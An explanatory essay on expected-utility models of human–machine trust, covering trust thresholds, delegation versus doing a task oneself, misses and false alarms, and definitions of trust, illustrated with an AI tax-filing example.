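# Expected utility as a model of trust between humans and machines

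## What a trust decision is

A trust decision is a choice about whether to depend on someone or something that may fail. Psychologists, philosophers, economists and management scholars study such choices between people, and engineers study them between people and machines. One family of models uses tools from the theory of choice under uncertainty. In these models, trusting makes sense when its possible results, each weighted by its probability, are better overall than those of the alternative.

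A shop owner has a tax return due. She has always done it herself, which takes several unpleasant evenings, but this year she could give her records to an AI system that would fill in the return and file it in her name. She is the *trustor*, the party who decides whether to depend on another, and the system is the *trustee*, the party she would depend on. A machine can also be the trustor, as when it has to decide whether to accept a person's correction. The person is then the trustee.

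If the system does the job well, she has her evenings free and perhaps gets a deduction she would have overlooked, but if it does the job badly, she pays the penalty. This exposure to loss is her *vulnerability*, and its size depends on her *outside option*, meaning what she would do and get if she did not trust the system. Her outside option is to do the return herself, which would take up her evenings and could also lead to mistakes. Her loss from a bad filing is therefore how much worse off it leaves her than doing the return herself would have.

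She needs a common scale to compare the two options. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is to the trustor, so it can cover money, lost evenings and worry about a letter from the tax office. The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. In the simplest version of the model, she lets the system file if the expected utility of doing so is at least as high as that of doing the return herself. This rule sets the lowest probability of success she will accept.

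### Attitude and willingness

In this model, trust shows up in a choice, but many researchers use the word for something that comes earlier, and they disagree about how long before the choice it comes.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and vulnerable. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) report in *To Trust or Distrust AI* that AI researchers use this definition more than any other. Lee and See had in mind accidents such as the crash of an Airbus A320, whose pilots failed to take the controls while the autopilot crashed the plane. In another accident, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators had the opposite problem. They rejected automatic controllers,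 which undermined the benefits the machines could have brought.

Lee and See call trust an attitude because they place it in a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. By their definition, the shop owner may trust the system for years without ever giving it a receipt.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust between people in organisations as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness is based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not she can watch or control them. Expectation alone isn't enough. An employee whose boss always punishes the bearer of bad news can predict what the boss will do, and keeps bad news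 to himself for that reason. Not every risk involves trust, either. A farmer who plants a crop takes a chance on the rain, but there is no other party for him to trust. Mayer and colleagues also held that the trustor takes a risk only when she acts on her willingness to be vulnerable.

A person can trust a machine under one definition but not the other. The shop owner may sincerely say that the system would probably get her return right, and still prepare it herself.

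*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024), from Sandia National Laboratories, proposed a model that joins trust as an attitude with trust as an intention. In this model, the trustor forms an intention to trust by weighing the attitude against perceived risk. The paper calls the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and uses "trust" only for the intention. "Perceived risk" means the gains and losses the trustor expects without the machine's help, not the danger of using the machine, so it is very nearly the same as the outside option.

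Wisniewski and colleagues connect the definitions a little more neatly than the older text by Mayer and colleagues allows. Mayer and colleagues also compared trust with perceived risk, but by "trust" they already meant the willingness, and the result of the comparison was the risky act. Wisniewski and colleagues read "trust" there as the attitude, which moves the comparison one step earlier. This makes little difference to a model of decisions, because the weighing comes before the act either way.

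The Sandia model has three layers: the actual prospects with and without the machine, the trustor's perception of both, and a yes-or-no decision to trust. Wisniewski and colleagues illustrate it with a commuter. An accident has blocked every lane of her usual road, and an up-to-date navigation system tells her to take the next exit. She believes that her usual road will get her there early and the detour will make her late, so she ignores the advice and sits in traffic. They call this inappropriate distrust because, given the actual prospects, she should have trusted the system. Trusting when one shouldn't is inappropriate trust. The other two combinations, trusting when one should and not trusting when one shouldn't, are appropriate.

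A trustor can make the wrong decision even with an accurate opinion of the machine. Suppose the shop owner knows exactly how often the tax system makes mistakes but greatly underestimates her own bookkeeping. She may hand over a return that she would have done better herself. Her trust would still count as well calibrated in Lee and See's sense, because it matches what the automation can do and her only error is about her own ability.

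The Sandia model has no rule for weighing the possible outcomes. Wisniewski and colleagues leave the trustor's strategy to the general literature on decision-making, and in one example they determine which decision *should* occur by comparing the most likely outcome of each option. That rule works poorly for tax returns. When a decent system files a return, the most likely result is a correct one, so the rule ignores the rare failure, however ruinous. An expected-utility comparison counts that failure at its probability times its size, which is one way to fill in the step the Sandia model leaves open.

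### Risk, contracts and warrant

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) holds that a user can trust an AI model only if the user perceives a risk. It argues that people trust in order to anticipate what another party will do when something might go wrong, so trust has no purpose where nothing can go wrong. The paper defines a risk as an event that the trustor would dislike, that comes from dealing with the trustee, and that may or may not happen. The user has to see both that the event would be bad and that it is possible. In the paper's example, a loan officer works with AI credit scores. A wrong score may lead to a default, and the officer must understand that scores can be wrong. On this account, an officer who thinks the scores are infallible doesn't trust them at all, which sounds slightly odd because that officer believes them most readily.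 It is less odd in terms of expected utility, because a user can still do the calculation when nothing is at stake or nothing is in doubt, but the result doesn't settle any open question.

The condition limits which tasks researchers can use to study trust. Jacovi and colleagues sorted seven language datasets from a benchmark for explainable AI by how much reading each demands of a person and by whether a wrong answer would hurt anyone. The cut-offs were rough, as they admit, and only two or three of the datasets met both criteria. By this standard, people's answers about whether they "trust" a model on a trivial task don't measure trust.

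A trust decision also depends on what the trustor trusts the machine to do. Jacovi and colleagues use the term "contract" for the behaviour, stated or assumed, that the user expects the model to keep to. A contract might be to give correct answers, keep data private, or treat groups of people alike. The shop owner might trust the system to add up her takings correctly but not to keep them confidential. Each contract has its own probability of success and its own loss, so the chance that the system succeeds is defined only for a particular contract.

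Even trusting a model to get the answer right depends on more than its accuracy score. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation then shows that the model does well on some kinds of case and badly on others, its accuracy stays the same, but the user can tell when to follow it. Similarly, a tax system whose errors all fall in, say, the valuation of unsold stock is a much better trustee for someone who knows this than for someone who doesn't.

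A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and trust is *warranted* if that capability causes the trust. One can test for warrant by imagining, or in some cases running, an experiment in which the model is made better or worse at its task, to see whether the user's trust rises or falls accordingly. If the user trusts the model because of its handsome interface, making its predictions worse will not change the trust, which was therefore unwarranted. Because warrant depends on the cause of trust and not on the outcome, a shop owner who trusts the system for its interface has unwarranted trust even if the system is excellent and the return comes back without a query.

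That differs from *misplaced trust*, which is trust in a trustee that does not merit it. *Misplaced distrust* is refusing to trust a trustee that does merit it, and the trustor then misses the gain that trusting would have brought. The shop owner can use any probability in an expected-utility comparison, whether she based it on the system's record or on the colour of its buttons. The concept of warrant is a check on such inputs, but it is not part of the model and has to be added.

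### Trust and reliance

*Reliance* is the observable act of using or following the trustee. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automated system but not have time to switch it on, or decide that doing so isn't worth the effort. People can also rely on someone they don't trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. Similarly, if the return is due at midnight and the shop owner has lost half her receipts, she may hand everything to the system even if she has a low opinion of it. Nickel and Vaesen (2012), in *Risk and Trust*, would not count that as trust, since they exclude reliance that comes only from coercion or from having no alternative.

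Researchers usually measure trust as an attitude with questionnaires. They can measure reliance, which is a behaviour, by observing people, for instance by counting how often they change their answer after seeing an AI recommendation. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that a study which measures only the behaviour has not measured trust.

Pettit (2004) instead treats reliance as the broad class and trust as one species of it. Most philosophers agree that trust is reliance plus some further ingredient, but they disagree about what the ingredient is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* explains that they usually tell the two apart by a difference Annette Baier noted: people are disappointed when an alarm clock fails, but may feel betrayed when a friend they trusted fails them. Jacovi and colleagues deny that AI software has intentions, but they speak of trust in AI because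 people ascribe intentions to it. They reserve "reliance" for machines to which the user ascribes none. On their view, whether the shop owner trusts the system or merely relies on it depends on whether she thinks of it as having intentions.

### Advice, prediction and definition

Comparing expected utilities leads to a choice, which is first of all an act of reliance. How the comparison relates to *trust* depends on what someone wants from the model. Nickel and Vaesen describe a tradition that sees trust as a bet on what other people will do. In their example, the organiser of a protest group under a repressive government wonders whether to invite a man named Ron. She weighs the benefit of gaining a useful member if he is trustworthy against the risk of going to prison if he isn't. People who favour this view have used it to make at least three separate claims.

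As advice, the claim is that a trustor *should* trust when trusting has the higher expected utility, given her probabilities and utilities. The fact that people often don't do this is no objection to the advice. It would be a problem for the advice if following it left people worse off by their own standards, or if they couldn't supply the probabilities and utilities. The advice also has to depend only on what the trustor can know. By the decision that should occur, Wisniewski and colleagues mean the one that fits the actual prospects, which the trustor generally doesn't know. So the shop owner could estimate carefully, follow the advice exactly, and still end up with what they call inappropriate trust.

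As a prediction, the claim is that people's choices actually shift with the odds and the stakes in the way the comparison implies. This can be true even if nobody calculates anything, just as a cyclist can balance without knowing any mechanics. Nickel and Vaesen point out that this appeals to social scientists, who can explain large social patterns from the choices of many individuals if they can assign each one preferences or subjective expected utilities. Experiments can refute the prediction without refuting the advice, because the formula could be sound even if hardly anyone follows it.

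The most ambitious claim is that trust is the willingness to make such a bet. The sociologist Diego Gambetta came close to this in a definition that Mayer and colleagues quote, in which trusting someone means thinking it probable enough that he will act to our benefit, or at least not to our harm, for us to consider cooperating with him. Good predictions would not be enough to establish this claim, because it fails if someone can take the bet without trusting, or trust without betting. The shop owner, for example, could follow the advice, behave exactly as predicted, and still truthfully say that she doesn't trust the machine. Critics already complain that accounts of this sort make no attempt to distinguish trust from mere reliance.

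## When trusting has the higher expected utility

To compare trusting the tax system with doing the return herself, the shop owner needs to know how likely the system is to succeed, how much she gains if it does, and how much she loses if it doesn't. From the gain and the loss, she can calculate the lowest probability of success she should accept.

### Coleman's rule

The best-known version of the rule comes from the sociologist Coleman (1990), in *Foundations of social theory*. Let p be the probability that the trustee succeeds. Let G be the trustor's gain if it succeeds and L her loss if it fails, both measured from her outside option. If she trusts, she has a chance p of gaining G and a chance 1 − p of losing L. Coleman's rule is that she trusts when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

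pG > (1 − p)L

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives pG > L − pL. Adding pL to both sides gives pG + pL > L, which is the same as p(G + L) > L. Dividing by G + L, which is positive, then leaves p by itself:

p > L/(L + G)

The right-hand side is the *trust threshold*. If p equals the threshold, the two options have the same expected utility.

*On the Reliability of Trusting* (James, 2001) expresses the rule in terms of odds: p/(1 − p) > L/G. If the loss is nine times the gain, the trustee has to succeed more than nine times for every failure. Many people will find this version easier to use, because they can guess how many times larger the loss would be than the gain without putting a number on either.

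James points out that a good reputation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. A trustor may trust only one of two equally reputable people because the ratio of loss to gain differs between the two cases. If the shop owner had a nephew who kept nine promises out of ten, she could sensibly let him water the plants in the shop window but not carry the week's takings to the bank, though her opinion of him would be the same in both cases.

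### Honoured trust, abused trust and no trust

Coleman's rule uses a gain and a loss but doesn't specify how to calculate them. *Determinants of trust* (Snijders and Keren, 1999) calculates them from the payoffs in a game devised by the economist David Kreps. One player, the trustor, decides whether to trust another. If she doesn't, the game ends and she receives y. If she does, she receives x if the other player honours her trust and z if he abuses it.

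Writing U for the utility of a payoff, she should trust when

p × U(x) + (1 − p) × U(z) > U(y)

and solving for p gives

p > (U(y) − U(z)) / (U(x) − U(z))

This is Coleman's threshold again. The numerator is L, the drop from y to z if she trusts and the other player abuses her trust. The denominator is the difference between her payoffs from honoured and abused trust. It equals L + G, the drop from y to z plus the rise from y to x.

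James mistakenly describes the denominator as the potential gain from trusting. The gain is only the part from y to x. Dividing the loss by the gain alone gives Coleman's L/G, which expresses odds and can easily be 9 or 20, above the maximum probability of 1.

The formula can be pictured as a ruler with abused trust at the bottom and honoured trust at the top. The threshold is how far up the ruler the outside option lies, as a fraction of the ruler's length. The trustee has to be very reliable if not trusting is nearly as good as having one's trust honoured, but an unreliable trustee will do if not trusting is nearly as bad as being let down. Only the relative distances matter, so adding 500 to all three utilities, or doubling them, does not change the threshold. This is convenient because utility has no natural zero or unit.

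Because the formula uses utilities rather than sums of money, it can also account for feelings. If the trustor would regret having trusted the wrong person, that regret lowers U(z) and raises her threshold. The trustee's guilt affects p instead, since someone who would feel bad about abusing her trust is less likely to do it. In *Do you trust?*, Snijders and Keren (2001) later ran experiments to measure how much such influences matter. The payoffs and the structure of the game strongly affected whether people trusted, while differences in how trusting people were in general had only a small effect. This is roughly what one would expect if payoffs set the threshold, although people could respond to payoffs without following this formula.

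### The tax return in numbers

Suppose a correct return filed by the AI system is worth 1,000 to the shop owner, counting her free evenings and any deduction she would have missed. A faulty one is worth −3,000, mostly because of the penalty. Doing the return herself is worth 600, after allowing for the evenings it takes and the chance that she makes a mistake.

Her gain G from a correct filing is 1,000 − 600 = 400. Her loss L from a faulty one is 600 − (−3,000) = 3,600, because she loses 3,000 and also misses out on the 600 from doing the work herself. Her threshold is therefore 3,600/4,000, or 0.90.

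If the system gets 95 returns in 100 right, letting it file is worth 0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × (−3,000) = 800 on average, which is 200 more than doing the return herself. If it gets only 85 in 100 right, the average falls to 400, which is 200 less than doing it herself. She should trust the better system and refuse the worse one, even though either would very likely get her return right.

Each time she trusts the system, she ends up either 400 better off or 3,600 worse off than if she had done the return herself. If she used the 95% system for twenty years and it failed once, the expected number of times, she would gain 400 in nineteen years and lose 3,600 in the other. Her total gain would be 4,000, an average of 200 a year.

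Now suppose that doing the return herself is worth only 200, perhaps because her records are in a bad state. The gain from a correct filing rises to 800, the loss from a faulty one falls to 3,200, and her threshold drops to 0.80. She should have refused the 85% system before, but using it now has an expected utility 200 higher than doing the return herself.

| Chance that the system is right | Average value of letting it file | Compared with an outside option of 600 | Compared with an outside option of 200 |
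|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 200 | −400 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 400 | −200 | +200 |
| 0.90 | 600 | 0 | +400 |
| 0.95 | 800 | +200 | +600 |

The system and the penalty are the same in both cases. Only the value of the outside option, doing the return herself, has changed. Each unit taken off that value raises the gain G by one and lowers the loss L by one, so their sum stays at 4,000. A change of 400 in the outside option therefore moves the threshold by 400/4,000, or ten percentage points.

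The loss from a faulty tax return depends partly on what the user would have done without the machine. Two shopkeepers could use the same system, face the same penalty and agree about how often the system fails, yet only one of them might be right to use it, because their alternatives differ. So nobody can work out how reliable a system that prepares tax returns has to be without knowing what its users would do otherwise.

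If the shop owner has lost half her receipts, can't do the return at all, and will be fined for filing after midnight, her outside option might be worth −1,000. Her threshold is then 2,000/4,000, so she should hand the job to any system that is right more than half the time, whatever she thinks of it. If doing the return herself were worth 1,000 or more, even a perfect system would give her no reason to switch.

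Some costs arise whether or not the trustee succeeds. *Clarifying Trust in Social Internet of Things* (2017), a paper about networks in which connected devices delegate tasks to one another, lists such a cost separately from the expected gain if the trustee succeeds and the expected damage if it fails. If the tax system charged a fee worth 40 to the shop owner, a correct return would be worth 960 to her and a faulty one −3,040. With 600 as her outside option, her threshold would rise from 0.90 to 0.91. Raising the value of doing the work herself by 40 would have the same effect on the threshold.

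One of James's complaints about models of this kind is that they offer no alternative to trust, because the game ends when the trustor declines. That seems too harsh, since the payoff y can stand for the value of whatever she does instead, which in the tax example is several evenings of bookkeeping. The complaint still has some force, because one number can hide a choice among several alternatives. The alternative James has in mind is to give the trustee the job and monitor the work, at some loss of utility.

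He also finds the explanation obvious: people trust when the probability of success is high enough and otherwise don't. He suggests it would be more interesting to know whether someone might trust a relatively untrustworthy person. Coleman's rule already allows for that, and though the rule may be obvious, the threshold in a particular case often isn't. If the truster would gain 100 from a success and lose 10 from a failure, the threshold is 10/110, or about 0.09, so a trustee who fails nine times out of ten is still worth trying.

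A further complaint is harder to answer. Both models take p as given and do not explain where the trustor gets it.

### Delegating or doing it oneself

In the tax example, the value of doing the return herself was a single number, 600. But the shop owner can make mistakes too, so her own work is also a gamble. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Principles of Trust for MAS*, set out a comparison that treats both options in this way. ("MAS" stands for multi-agent systems, in which several pieces of software work together or compete.) Delegating has its own probability of success, its own utility if it succeeds and its own utility if it fails. So does acting oneself. With p for the trustee's chance of success and q for the trustor's own, she should delegate when

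p × (delegated success) + (1 − p) × (delegated failure) > q × (own success) + (1 − q) × (own failure)

The comparison needs four utilities because the same result can be worth different amounts depending on who produced it. Suppose the shop owner loses 300 by preparing her own return, counting both her evenings and the deduction she tends to overlook. A correct return that she prepares herself is then worth 700 instead of 1,000, and a faulty one is worth −3,300, because she loses the 300 and still pays the penalty. If she gets her returns right 97.5% of the time, doing the work herself is worth 0.975 × 700 + 0.025 × (−3,300), which is the 600 from before.

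Her threshold for the machine is still 0.90, so she should accept a system that makes mistakes up to four times as often as she does. The common standard that a machine should be at least as good as the person it replaces would be too strict here. A faulty return is 4,000 worse than a correct one, whoever prepares it, so the 300 she saves by delegating makes up for a loss of 300/4,000, or 7.5 percentage points, of reliability. If delegating were more trouble than doing the job herself, as when a task takes longer to explain than to do, the machine would have to be more reliable than she is.

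The lower outside option also reflects her own reliability. If she gets only 87.5% of her returns right, doing the work herself is worth 200, and her threshold for trusting the system is 0.80. Now suppose she underrates her own bookkeeping, believing she is right 87.5% of the time when the true figure is 97.5%. If the system is right 85% of the time, she lets it file, expecting to gain 200 over doing the work herself, but on average she loses 200.

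The two failures needn't be equally bad either. A tax office might be more lenient with a shopkeeper who made an honest mistake than with one who let software file a return she hadn't read. If her own mistakes left her at −1,300 instead of −3,300, and she still got 97.5% of her returns right, doing the work herself would be worth 650, and the threshold for the machine would rise to about 0.91.

Castelfranchi and Falcone also partly answer the complaint about where p comes from. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000), they build a "degree of trust" from separate beliefs about the trustee and its circumstances. These include the beliefs that the trustee will have the opportunity to do the task, that it has the ability, and that it will actually do it. If the trustee has a mind of its own, they split the last belief into whether it intends to do the task and whether it will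 stick to that intention. The trustor assigns each belief a number for its credibility and multiplies the numbers.

For the tax system, opportunity might mean that the shop owner's records are complete enough to work from. Ability would be its skill at preparing returns, and the remaining belief would be that it will submit the return without stalling partway. If she gives these probabilities of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, their product is about 0.95, which is above her threshold of 0.90, so she should let it file. If she gives each a probability of 0.95, the product is only about 0.86, and she has good reason to refuse even though she is quite confident on every point.

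The multiplication only works if the beliefs are independent, as Castelfranchi and Falcone assume. That is doubtful here, because missing receipts may also make the system more likely to get the remaining figures wrong. To allow for this, the shop owner would have to estimate the system's ability given the records she has. Using the degree of trust as p is also a problem because, in their model, a belief's credibility reflects both how probable the trustor thinks something is and how much she trusts the belief itself, so the result isn't purely a probability. They would also object to reducing trust to this number.

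Doing the job oneself is rarely the only alternative. Castelfranchi and Falcone note that the full comparison must also include other possible delegations and actions, and their later book, *Trust Theory* (2010), has a section that extends the decision to a set of possible trustees. The shop owner might hire an accountant who gets 99% of returns right and whose fee lowers her utility by 250. Hiring him is worth 1,000 − 250 − 0.01 × 4,000, or 710. This is better than doing the return herself, so hiring him becomes her outside option and her threshold for the AI system rises to about 0.93. A system that is right 92% of the time would be worth 680 to her, which is better than doing the return herself but worse than hiring the accountant.

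Trusting should therefore be compared with the best alternative. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) makes a similar comparison to determine when to delegate to an AI system, comparing delegation with the best option the person would choose for herself. The paper assumes that both the person and the system maximise expected utility and revise their probabilities as evidence comes in. It acknowledges that this is rarely true, especially of AI systems built on neural networks, whose preferences may shift with the context or even be circular. The paper defends the assumption as a benchmark for rational delegation that people can adjust for their own limitations and circumstances.

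### Misses and false alarms

So far the trustee could fail in only one way. Many machines warn people of problems, and these can fail in two ways. They can stay silent when there is a problem (a miss) or raise the alarm when there isn't one (a false alarm). *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a way to decide whether a person or an automated system should do this job.

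Their method requires the probability of a miss and the probability of a false alarm, for both the person and the automation. It also requires some figures that are the same whoever does the job: how often failures occur in the first place, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. As in the tax example, the better choice is the one with the higher expected value. If correct decisions cost nothing, this means choosing the detector with the lower expected cost of errors. That cost is

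(chance of a failure) × (miss rate) × (cost of a miss) + (chance of no failure) × (false-alarm rate) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a waterworks has to find pumps that are about to fail and can use either an automatic monitor or an engineer. Out of every 10,000 inspections, 100 are of pumps that are about to fail. A missed failure costs 10,000 in repairs and flood damage, and a false alarm costs 100 because someone takes apart a sound pump. The monitor misses 40% of the failing pumps and raises false alarms for 1% of the sound ones. The engineer misses 10% of the failing pumps but raises false alarms for 5% of the sound ones.

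| Per 10,000 inspections | Monitor | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Failing pumps missed | 40 | 10 |
| False alarms | 99 | 495 |
| Total errors | 139 | 505 |
| Cost of misses | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost of false alarms | 9,900 | 49,500 |
| Total cost of errors | 409,900 | 149,500 |

The monitor is right in 98.6% of inspections and the engineer in only about 95%, but the monitor's errors would cost the waterworks well over twice as much because far more of them are of the expensive kind. The waterworks should therefore prefer the engineer unless each of his inspections costs about 26 more than one of the monitor's, because his wages would then use up the savings.

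The frequency of pump failures matters just as much. If only one pump in 10,000 were about to fail, nearly all the errors would be false alarms. The expected cost would be about 14,000 for the monitor and about 51,000 for the engineer, so the monitor would be the better choice, even though neither had become more or less accurate. With these costs, the engineer is the better choice only if more than about one pump in 750 is about to fail. Testing both detectors on a batch of pumps in which half were faulty could measure their miss and false-alarm rates accurately and still be misleading about which one to use.

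The waterworks could also adjust the monitor. As Sheridan and Parasuraman note, the same method can compare different modes of automation. Suppose the monitor had a more sensitive setting, on which it missed 8% of failing pumps and raised false alarms for 6% of sound ones. With 100 failing pumps in 10,000, it would make 602 errors, more than either the engineer or the monitor on its original setting. But those errors would cost 139,400, which is less than the engineer's and makes this the cheapest of the three options. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss standards other than expected value for such a choice.

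A tax system can also go wrong in different ways, by claiming a deduction the law doesn't allow or by overlooking one it does. Suppose one system gets 97% of returns right and its mistakes are all unlawful claims, which leave the shop owner at −3,000. Using it is worth 880 on average. A more cautious system gets only 93% right, but its mistakes are all overlooked deductions, which leave her at 500, so using it is worth 965 on average. The cautious system is the better choice even though it makes more than twice as many mistakes. Her threshold for it is only 0.20, because when it fails she is just 100 worse off than if she had done the return herself.

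## How the payoffs represent vulnerability

The shop owner's trust threshold depends on her gain G from a correct return and her loss L from a faulty one. The model represents her vulnerability only through G and L, so the result depends on what she counts as a gain or a loss.

### Four ways a decision can turn out

The AI system would get this year's return either right or wrong, and the shop owner either lets it file or does the work herself. Doing it herself is again worth 600 on average.

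| | The system would get it right | The system would get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She lets it file | Warranted trust: 1,000, a gain of 400 | Misplaced trust: −3,000, a loss of 3,600 |
| She does it herself | Misplaced distrust: 600, a missed gain of 400 | Justified refusal: 600, an avoided loss of 3,600 |

The labels simplify by judging the system on a single return. A system that gets 95 returns in 100 right generally deserves her trust, so if it fails her this year, she made a reasonable decision and was unlucky. The table also can't show whether she trusted the system because of its ability or its attractive interface.

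Misplaced distrust costs her much less on each occasion than misplaced trust, but it can go on for years. If she refused the 95% system for twenty years, she would forgo an expected gain of 4,000. She would probably never find out, because the tax office contacts people whose returns are wrong, but nobody would tell her that a system she didn't use would have got hers right.

Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Humble Machines*, argue that organisations neglect this kind of cost when they use AI to decide which people to trust. In these cases the trustor is the organisation, acting through its system, and the trustee is someone who wants a loan or a welfare payment. Organisations tend to focus on the cost of trusting the wrong person, such as a borrower who defaults.

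Suppose a bank earns 1,000 in interest if a borrower repays and loses 9,000 if he defaults. Its threshold is 9,000/10,000, so it lends only to people with at least a 90% chance of repaying. Now suppose a refusal costs an applicant 2,000 if he would have repaid, perhaps because he has to borrow elsewhere on worse terms. If the bank counted his cost as well as its own missed interest, refusing him would cost 3,000, and the threshold would fall to 9,000/12,000, or 75%. An applicant with an 80% chance of repaying would then get the loan.

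The bank has little reason to count the 2,000 loss, because the applicant bears it. It also has no record of which rejections were mistakes. If it turns away 1,000 people who each have an 80% chance of repaying, about 800 would have repaid, but the bank's data will not show this. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Knowles and colleagues add that a system's rejections can seem to confirm a false belief about applicants. If officials think that a large share of claimants are cheats, a system that rejects a large share of them appears to be working.

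They give the example of Indiana, where a system meant to cut waste and fraud in welfare wrongly ended the benefits of thousands of people. An automated message told them they had failed to cooperate in establishing their eligibility. Some could no longer afford food or life-saving treatment.

Knowles and colleagues suggest that an organisation look for such mistakes by accepting some applicants at random from a band around its threshold and seeing how they turn out. It could also pass the uncertain cases to a person. Both methods cost money, and random acceptance means making some loans on which the bank expects a loss. Knowles and colleagues also think that people distrust AI partly because they fear it will wrongly distrust them. That is plausible, but they offer it as an exploratory theory and support it with cases rather than experiments.

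### Must the possible loss exceed the possible gain?

Some researchers use the sizes of the gain and the loss to decide whether a choice involves trust at all. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, quotes a 1962 definition by the psychologist Morton Deutsch. Deutsch describes a person facing a path that could lead to benefit or harm, depending on another person's behaviour. If the harm looks greater to her than the benefit and she still takes the path, she makes a trusting choice.

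If she measures both amounts from her outside option, Deutsch's condition is that L is greater than G, which is the same as a trust threshold above 0.5.

Castelfranchi and Falcone call this restriction arbitrary. They say it doesn't match ordinary speech, and they credit Coleman with observing that it leaves out important examples of trust. They agree with Deutsch that greater risk calls for more trust, but they think trust comes in degrees and applies to any uncertain plan that depends on someone else, even when there is little to lose.

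Three versions of the tax example show what is at issue. One of them uses the cautious system, whose only mistakes are overlooked deductions.

| Case | Gain | Loss | Threshold | Trust for Deutsch? | Trust for Castelfranchi and Falcone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system, good records | 400 | 3,600 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary system, half the receipts lost | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.50 | No | Yes |
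| Cautious system, good records | 400 | 100 | 0.20 | No | Yes |

Losing her receipts makes the shop owner's outside option much worse, so on Deutsch's condition she no longer trusts the system when she lets it file, even though the system and the penalty she faces if it fails are the same. Deutsch himself seems to have thought that a person without a decent alternative can still show trust, so he probably wouldn't have defended his condition by denying this. Marsh recounts how Deutsch used the story of a princess's suitor, whom the king has thrown into a pit with two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a lady. The princess points to a door and the suitor opens it at once. Deutsch listed despair among the kinds of trust that might explain this, since the suitor faces certain execution if he stays where he is.

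The suitor would also die if he stayed in the pit, so compared with staying, he loses nothing by meeting the tiger. For Deutsch's condition to cover trust out of despair, we therefore have to measure the loss from a different starting point, such as the suitor's life before the king found out about him. The choice of starting point doesn't affect Coleman's threshold, but it can change whether a harm looks larger than a benefit, which Deutsch's condition depends on.

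Castelfranchi and Falcone raise another difficulty about what to count as a loss. If a plan fails, the trustor misses the benefit she hoped for and also loses the time and money she put in. Suppose the shop owner counted both the missed gain of 400 and an hour spent scanning receipts as losses. Her loss would then exceed 400 however harmless the system's mistakes were, and every case would meet Deutsch's condition. They doubt that Deutsch meant this and think he had in mind cases in which failure also damages something else, such as the trustor's reputation.

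They also read Deutsch as saying that people trust when sensible reasoning would tell them not to. But trust can be rational even when the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. The shop owner stands to lose nine times as much as she could gain from the 95% system, and she still does better on average by using it.

### How a robot can recognise trust

A robot that works with people needs a test for trust that it can compute. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) describes one. It builds on earlier work by Wagner and Arkin, in which a robot modeled its human partner to predict what the person would do.

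Their test uses an *outcome matrix*, a table of what each party gets from each combination of their actions. The four-case table above is the shop owner's half of such a matrix. A situation calls for trust if the trustor has to act without knowing what the trustee will do and these conditions hold:

- If she trusts, her outcome depends on what the trustee does, by more than some minimum amount.
- If she doesn't trust, her outcome hardly depends on the trustee.
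- She does best if the trustee keeps her trust and worst if it violates her trust, and refusing to trust lies in between.
- She believes the trustee is likely enough to keep her trust.

The tax example meets the conditions on payoffs. Letting the system file her return is worth 1,000 if it does well and −3,000 if it does badly, while filing it herself is worth 600 either way. The cautious system would also meet the conditions if the difference of 500 between its good and bad outcomes is above the minimum. In practice, Wagner and colleagues side with Deutsch's critics, because they require the outcomes to come in a certain order but don't require the loss to exceed the gain.

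They don't say how likely is likely enough, and simply use a constant. Coleman's rule gets that number from the payoffs.

In this model, risk is the probability that the trustee violates trust multiplied by the difference between the payoffs for kept and violated trust. For the tax system this difference is 1,000 − (−3,000) = 4,000, so the risk is 0.05 × 4,000 = 200 for the 95% system and 0.15 × 4,000 = 600 for the 85% system. The trustor then compares the risk with her own tolerance for risks of that type.

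This agrees with Coleman's rule if the tolerance equals G. Coleman's rule requires the probability of failure to be below G/(L + G), and multiplying both sides by L + G gives

(probability of failure) × (L + G) < G

The left-hand side is risk as Wagner and colleagues define it. With G at 400, the shop owner should accept a risk of 200 and refuse one of 600, as before. But if doing the return herself were worth only 200, G would be 800 and she should accept the 85% system. A robot with a fixed tolerance of 400 would still refuse it, because their measure of risk doesn't include the outside option.

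### What people did with the robot's advice

Wagner and colleagues tested whether their conditions for trust match people's judgments. They asked 128 people online to read twelve short stories each, in which characters had to invest money, find their way somewhere or hire someone. Each story described the outcomes in a matrix. When the matrix met the conditions, 93% of 640 answers agreed that the situation involved trust. When it didn't, only 66% of 896 answers agreed that no trust was involved.

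Much of the disagreement came from stories in which the trustor had no control and depended entirely on the other party. Many people apparently think someone can trust without having a choice. A decision model doesn't apply to such cases because there are no options to compare.

In other online experiments, people had to escape a simulated maze and could choose to follow a robot. Some received about $2 for taking part and up to $1 more for getting out quickly. After the robot guided them badly, they tended to report less trust in it, but the share who chose to follow it in a second maze fell by only 30%. Others got no bonus and had to imagine an emergency in which they would survive only if they found the exit in time. They were about 15% less likely to follow the robot at first, and a single failure reduced following by 50%, roughly in line with the trust they reported.

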